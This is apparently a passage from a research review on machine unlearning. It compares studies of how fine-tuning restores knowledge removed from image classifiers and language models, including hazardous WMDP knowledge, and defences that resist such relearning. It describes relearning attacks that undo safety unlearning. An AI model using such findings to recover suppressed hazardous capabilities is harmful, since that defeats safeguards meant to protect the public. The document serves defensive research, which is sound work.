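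The most likely reason is that a single change to the weights had suppressed both subjects, so undoing it for one undid it for the other. But the effect depended heavily on the vector. When Dang and colleagues instead used a direction associated with truthful answers, five biology samples left accuracy on biology at 25.3 per cent, and five cybersecurity samples raised it only to 34.3 per cent. Larger samples of forget data, or of other text from the same fields, fully restored the knowledge.

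Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the forgotten knowledge at any sample size. A likely reason is that Dang and colleagues had also used Wikipedia text as the retain set during unlearning, with a strong penalty on any change to its activations. This kept the model close to its original behaviour on such text, like the two-weight model at (0.6, 1.4), so fine-tuning had little damage to repair. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because the largest run took 3,000 steps, with three passes over the data and one sample per step.

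That explanation doesn't account for the recovery that Łucki and colleagues reported, because RMU, the method they tested, uses Wikipedia text in the same way on WMDP. Both groups tested Zephyr-7B, and Dang and colleagues took their relearning procedure from Łucki and colleagues, so different meanings of "unrelated" can't easily explain the disagreement.

The remaining difference is how the two methods treat forget text. RMU pushes the model's activations towards the same random vector for every text, while the newer method adds a vector to each text's original activations. RMU may therefore leave a cruder fault that almost any fine-tuning can correct. This is a guess, because Dang and colleagues did not include RMU in their relearning tests. Running both methods from the same original weights, with the same Wikipedia samples, would show whether the unlearning method is responsible. Measuring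 the angle between the Wikipedia and forget gradients before relearning would also test the mechanism.

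## Whether pushing the weights away slows recovery, and at what cost

In the image-classifier experiments, unlearning methods that moved models further from the original tended to allow less relearning, but the methods also differed in many other ways. A better test of cause is to increase the distance deliberately and see whether relearning slows. Siddiqui and colleagues did this with image classifiers, and Tran and Woo did something similar with classifiers and an image generator. In the classifiers, large changes to the weights made forgotten images harder to recover. These changes usually lowered accuracy as well, so a model may relearn slowly because the change damaged it.

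### Three methods for separating the models

Siddiqui and colleagues designed three methods to separate the unlearned model from the original. Weight Distortion adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly. In outline, it minimises

L_retain(w) − β · ‖w − w0‖,

where w0 is the original weights and β sets the size of the reward. Neither method trains on the forget set.

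Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning tries to raise a barrier instead. It minimises

L_retain(w) − 0.001 · L_both(½(w0 + w)),

where the second term is the loss of the halfway model on examples from both the retain set and the forget set. Training therefore raises the loss at the midpoint while keeping it low at the unlearned model.

On CIFAR-10, the first two methods resisted relearning better than Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning, which raised a larger barrier but moved the weights much less. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest this is because that method acts on the model's outputs and changes the weights only indirectly.

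Most of these results appear only in charts, but a table in the appendix gives numbers for Weight Distortion after different lengths of fine-tuning. It compares them with results for fine-tuning with weight decay, which moves the weights more gradually. Relearning used only the retain set, and the forget set consisted of atypical aeroplanes.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Test accuracy before relearning | Forget-set accuracy before | Test accuracy after relearning | Forget-set accuracy after |
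|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 93.8% | 100% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 92.8% | 66.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 90.1% | 61.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 86.3% | 52.8% | 89.9% | 61.4% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0% | 45.8% | 89.6% | 58.6% |

Weight Distortion resisted relearning almost as well after one epoch as after 100. This helps to separate the effects of distance and training time, which probably increase together in longer runs with weight decay. Weight Distortion moves the weights at the start by adding noise. One epoch is about 390 steps, which at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ could move a weight by only about 0.004, far less than the noise typically does. Although one epoch left little time for gradual forgetting, most of the lost accuracy did not return during relearning.

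Some memory survived, as it had after weight decay. After relearning, Weight Distortion models classified about 60 per cent of the forgotten aeroplane images correctly, compared with just under 50 per cent for the retrained model.

The experiment also can't show that distance itself is what matters, because the noise is large enough to destroy much of what a layer has learned. A common rule initializes the largest layers of ResNet-18 with random weights whose standard deviation is about 0.021. Adding noise of 0.02 is therefore similar to adding a new network's weights to a trained network's and training the result. To isolate distance, an experiment would need to compare the noise with an equally large weight change that leaves the network's function intact.

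### The cost in test accuracy

Resistance to relearning came with lower test accuracy. After one epoch, the Weight Distortion model was about 9 percentage points less accurate on test images than the model with weight decay, which had barely changed from the original. Relearning reduced the gap to under 4 points. After 100 epochs and relearning, the Weight Distortion model had recovered about 8 points less of the forget set than the weight decay model, and its test accuracy was about 3 points lower.

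The results for Weight Dist Reg on ResNet-34 point to the same trade-off. The method did not resist relearning there, and its test accuracy was unusually high compared with the other experiments. The weights may not have moved far enough, or the resistance on the smaller network may have come from damage to that network.

On Imagenette, the distance reward hardly made the model forget. Before relearning, the Weight Dist Reg model classified 84.4 per cent of the forget set correctly, about as much as SCRUB and far more than the retrained model's 67.5 per cent. Its forget-set accuracy then fell to 73.9 per cent during retain-only relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues count this as robustness, but the model had not yet forgotten most of the images when relearning began. Weight Distortion forgot more, and relearning raised its forget-set accuracy from 74.0 to 78.9 per cent. Before relearning, both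 methods had test accuracy about four points below the retrained model's.

### Separating models that have already unlearned

Siddiqui and colleagues also applied Weight Dist Reg and Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning as a second phase of training, on models that had already been through unlearning with SCRUB, circuit breakers or Weight Distortion. This is a better comparison than one between separate unlearning methods, because each second phase starts from the same unlearned model.

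They compared the two with TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a defence originally designed for language models. TAR simulates relearning during training and teaches the model to remain uncertain about the forgotten material afterwards. It also keeps the model's internal representations close to those of the unlearned model it started from.

TAR added no resistance and took about nine hours to run, compared with two and a half for a typical unlearning method and three for training the original classifier. Weight Dist Reg and Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning both made models unlearned with SCRUB or circuit breakers substantially more resistant. Neither helped after Weight Distortion, which had already made the model fairly resistant.

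The comparison suggests that something about separating the models helps. It doesn't show how much distance is needed, because Siddiqui and colleagues published no distances for the two-phase models. The second phase also adds training, and they did not test how much resistance the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning would add. TAR is only a partial control for this, because its penalty on changes to the representations may also prevent the forgetting that extra training would cause. TAR's failure may also reflect settings poorly suited to small classifiers.

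### Noise and weight decay in Tran and Woo's method

Tran and Woo push the weights towards a random starting point while the model unlearns. Their Influence Eliminating Unlearning updates the weights as follows:

w ← α·w + (1 − α)·z − η·g_retain + c·η·g_forget.

Here z is a fresh set of random starting weights at each step, η is the learning rate, and the two gradients are of the retain loss and the forget loss. The constant c controls gradient ascent on the forget set. The constant α controls both noise and weight decay, because the update shrinks the current weights as it mixes in the random ones.

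Tran and Woo argue that enough repetitions would make a trained network resemble a newly initialised one. The noise is too weak to do this when α is 0.9999, the value they used for CIFAR-10. The random draws largely cancel out, so the accumulated noise never exceeds about 0.7 per cent of the spread of ordinary starting weights. The shrinking is much stronger. If the update applies at every batch, forgetting 30 per cent of CIFAR-10 takes about 27,400 steps, which would shrink the old weights to about 6 per cent of their size if gradients did not rebuild them. The method is therefore closer to strong weight decay than to Weight Distortion.

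They tested gradient ascent alone, noise with weight decay alone, and the two together. When ResNet-50 had to forget a random 30 per cent of TinyImageNet, the costs in accuracy were small:

| Model | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on forgotten images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.0% | 47.0% | 54.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 91.6% | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| Noise and weight decay | 88.1% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
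| Both | 88.5% | 51.8% | 53.6% |

The variants with noise and weight decay generally had high relearning convergence delays, and combining them with gradient ascent did not bring the model closer to the retrained one. In a further test on CIFAR-100, stronger noise and decay lengthened the delay and slightly reduced accuracy, but too much made accuracy collapse. These results show that the method can slow relearning without much loss of accuracy. They don't separate the effects of noise and weight decay, because α controls both. They also don't isolate the effect of distance, because the comparisons use accuracy and delay but not how far the weights moved.

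The retrained model's delay is also a useful upper limit on how much delay forgetting alone can explain. In one of Tran and Woo's comparisons, the retrained model's delay was 44.9, against 30.8 for random relabelling, 8.4 for SCRUB and 4.3 for fine-tuning on the retain set. A model with a longer delay hasn't forgotten more completely, because the retrained model had nothing to forget. The extra delay would have to come from something else, such as damage or deliberate suppression of the right answers.

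The benefit did not carry over to Stable Diffusion. Adding noise and weight decay to an existing unlearning method cut the share of nude images from 41 to 22 per cent, but the model then relearned slightly faster. After relearning, images from all the models closely resembled those from the original. The 1,000-step run may have been too short to move the weights far, since with α at 0.9999 weight decay alone shrinks the old weights by only about a tenth over that many steps.

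### Averaging unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri report that combining models along a path between two unlearned models can improve resistance to relearning. If the combination is an average of the weights, this result is hard to reconcile with the proximity argument, because the average is never further from the original model than the more distant of the two unlearned models, and is usually closer.

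An average along a curved path could still be further from the original model than the endpoints are, because the curve may bend away from the original. Measuring the distance from the original to the averaged model and to both endpoints would show whether it is. If the average were both closer to the original and more resistant to relearning than the endpoints, distance could not explain its resistance.

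The direction of the weight change might explain such a result. Averaging preserves the changes that two unlearning runs share and shrinks those that differ. If the shared changes suppress the forgotten knowledge and the rest are mostly accidental damage, averaging would leave less damage for relearning to repair. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit Sondej and Yang's finding that disruptive forgetting is easier to reverse.

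### How slow learning can look like forgetting

A damaged model may relearn slowly because it learns everything slowly. Siddiqui and colleagues' figures provide some evidence against this, since the test accuracy of the one-epoch Weight Distortion model rose by almost 6 points during relearning, so the model could still learn. But improving on ordinary images may be easier than relearning to classify unusual ones.

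Methods that increase distance can also slow learning without causing damage. For example, tripling the weights that feed into a normalisation layer adds distance but hardly changes the layer's output. Relearning depends on turning the weight vector, and a vector three times as long needs steps three times as large to turn by the same angle. At a fixed learning rate, Adam would therefore take about three times as many steps to learn anything through those weights. Plain gradient descent would take about nine times as many, because the gradient also becomes a third as large.

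Weight Dist Reg rewards this kind of growth, and random noise also tends to increase the norm of the weights. Some of the resistance to relearning could therefore come from using a learning rate that is too low for the larger weights. Growth can't explain the resistance after fine-tuning with weight decay, which shrinks the weights and should make their direction change faster. That resistance is better evidence that memories had actually faded.

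### Resistance and learning ability in language models

Damage from methods that increase distance may be harder to repair in language models than in classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues could repair a noisy classifier by fine-tuning it on 99 per cent of its original training data, but a language model's retain set is usually a tiny part of what it learned from, so fine-tuning may not restore the rest. In Chen and colleagues' test on Qwen, random noise lowered general knowledge more than hazardous knowledge. Tran and Woo say that applying their method to language remains an open problem.

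Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, tested directly whether a defence against relearning also makes a language model worse at learning. Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning, trains with LoRA and has four main steps:

1. Start with a model that has already unlearned, and keep a frozen copy as a reference.
2. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the defended model on answers from the forget set, and record how the weights change.
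3. Add the recorded change to both the defended model and the reference.
4. Train the defended model so that, with this change added, it still fails on the forget set but matches the reference on the retain set.

The reference receives the same change because useful learning also alters a model's predictions. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a word in a retained answer from 0.3 to 0.5. If the reference stayed at 0.3, the defence would learn to undo this improvement. Updating the reference raises its probability to 0.5 too, which leaves no difference for the defence to correct. Li and colleagues choose among saved versions of the defended model by checking how well each learns to classify news stories.

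They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, using TOFU and FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people. To measure relearning, they trained each model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. They tried several learning rates and training lengths and reported the highest recovery. The table shows results for Llama after gradient difference on TOFU. Recovery is word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100. The last column is accuracy on news classification after training on that task.

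| Model | Weight on matching the reference | Recovery | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 86.7% |
| Unlearned, no defence | – | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Fixed reference | 1 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Updated reference | 1 | 25.0 | 85.2% |
| Fixed reference | 3 | 9.7 | 74.4% |
| Updated reference | 3 | 11.3 | 84.6% |

The model resisted relearning almost equally well with either kind of reference, but its ability to learn the new task differed greatly. A relearning test alone would have slightly favoured the fixed reference, especially at the stronger setting, where the model scored 10 points lower on news classification.

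Li and colleagues also followed three models through 891 steps of training on news stories. All three started at about 61 per cent accuracy. The model defended with a fixed reference recovered the least of the forgotten material, 0.3 points, but also learned the new task least well. The model with an updated reference recovered 0.9 points and finished with the highest accuracy. The undefended model recovered 2.9 points, although the news stories had nothing to do with the forgotten authors.

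Across three unlearning methods, two benchmarks and two language models, Update-Matched Unlearning lowered recovery by an average of 28.8 points after training on a tenth of the forget set. It lowered recovery by 9.9 points after training on general instructions, while average accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. Those tasks included judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases and solving mathematics problems, which Li and colleagues had not used to select the models.

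A model that resists relearning may still be able to learn other tasks. Before any defence was added, NPO hardly recovered on TOFU with Llama, scoring about 18 before and after retraining, while RMU recovered to 88. But NPO scored higher than RMU on news classification, at 83.5 per cent compared with 79.7. NPO adds no pressure to move the weights far from the original, so strong resistance in this test did not require such pressure. However, the forget set had only 40 questions, so a tenth of it gave the model only about four to relearn from.

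Li and colleagues vary how they train the defence, not how far the weights move, so these experiments don't test the proximity argument directly. They also mainly measure final accuracy on new skills, while the forgotten material consists of facts. A model could learn to sort news stories well and still be slow to memorise a new author's birthplace.

### A control for damaged models

A better control would compare how fast a model relearns forgotten facts with how fast it learns new ones. TOFU is well suited to this because researchers can invent a second set of authors with the same types of questions and answers. They would compare models with equal utility and count the steps each needs to reach the same score on both sets. The following numbers are invented:

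| Model | Steps to relearn the forgotten authors | Steps to learn new authors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 200 | 200 |
| Unlearned, undamaged | 20 | 200 |
| Unlearned, slow to learn | 200 | 2,000 |
| Unlearned, knowledge removed | 200 | 200 |

The slow model relearns the forgotten authors ten times as fast as it learns new ones. The ratio is the same for the undamaged model, so the slow model has probably kept just as much about those authors. The model in the last row relearns them no faster than it learns new ones. Measuring only relearning speed would miss this difference, because by that measure the slow model looks as good as the retrained one.

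The same control would work for image classifiers if researchers replaced the new authors with atypical images that the original model never saw. Tuning the learning rate separately for each model would also prevent larger weights from making relearning look slow. To test the effect of distance, researchers could then apply Weight Distortion at several noise levels, record how far the weights move at each, and check whether the advantage in relearning shrinks as that distance grows.
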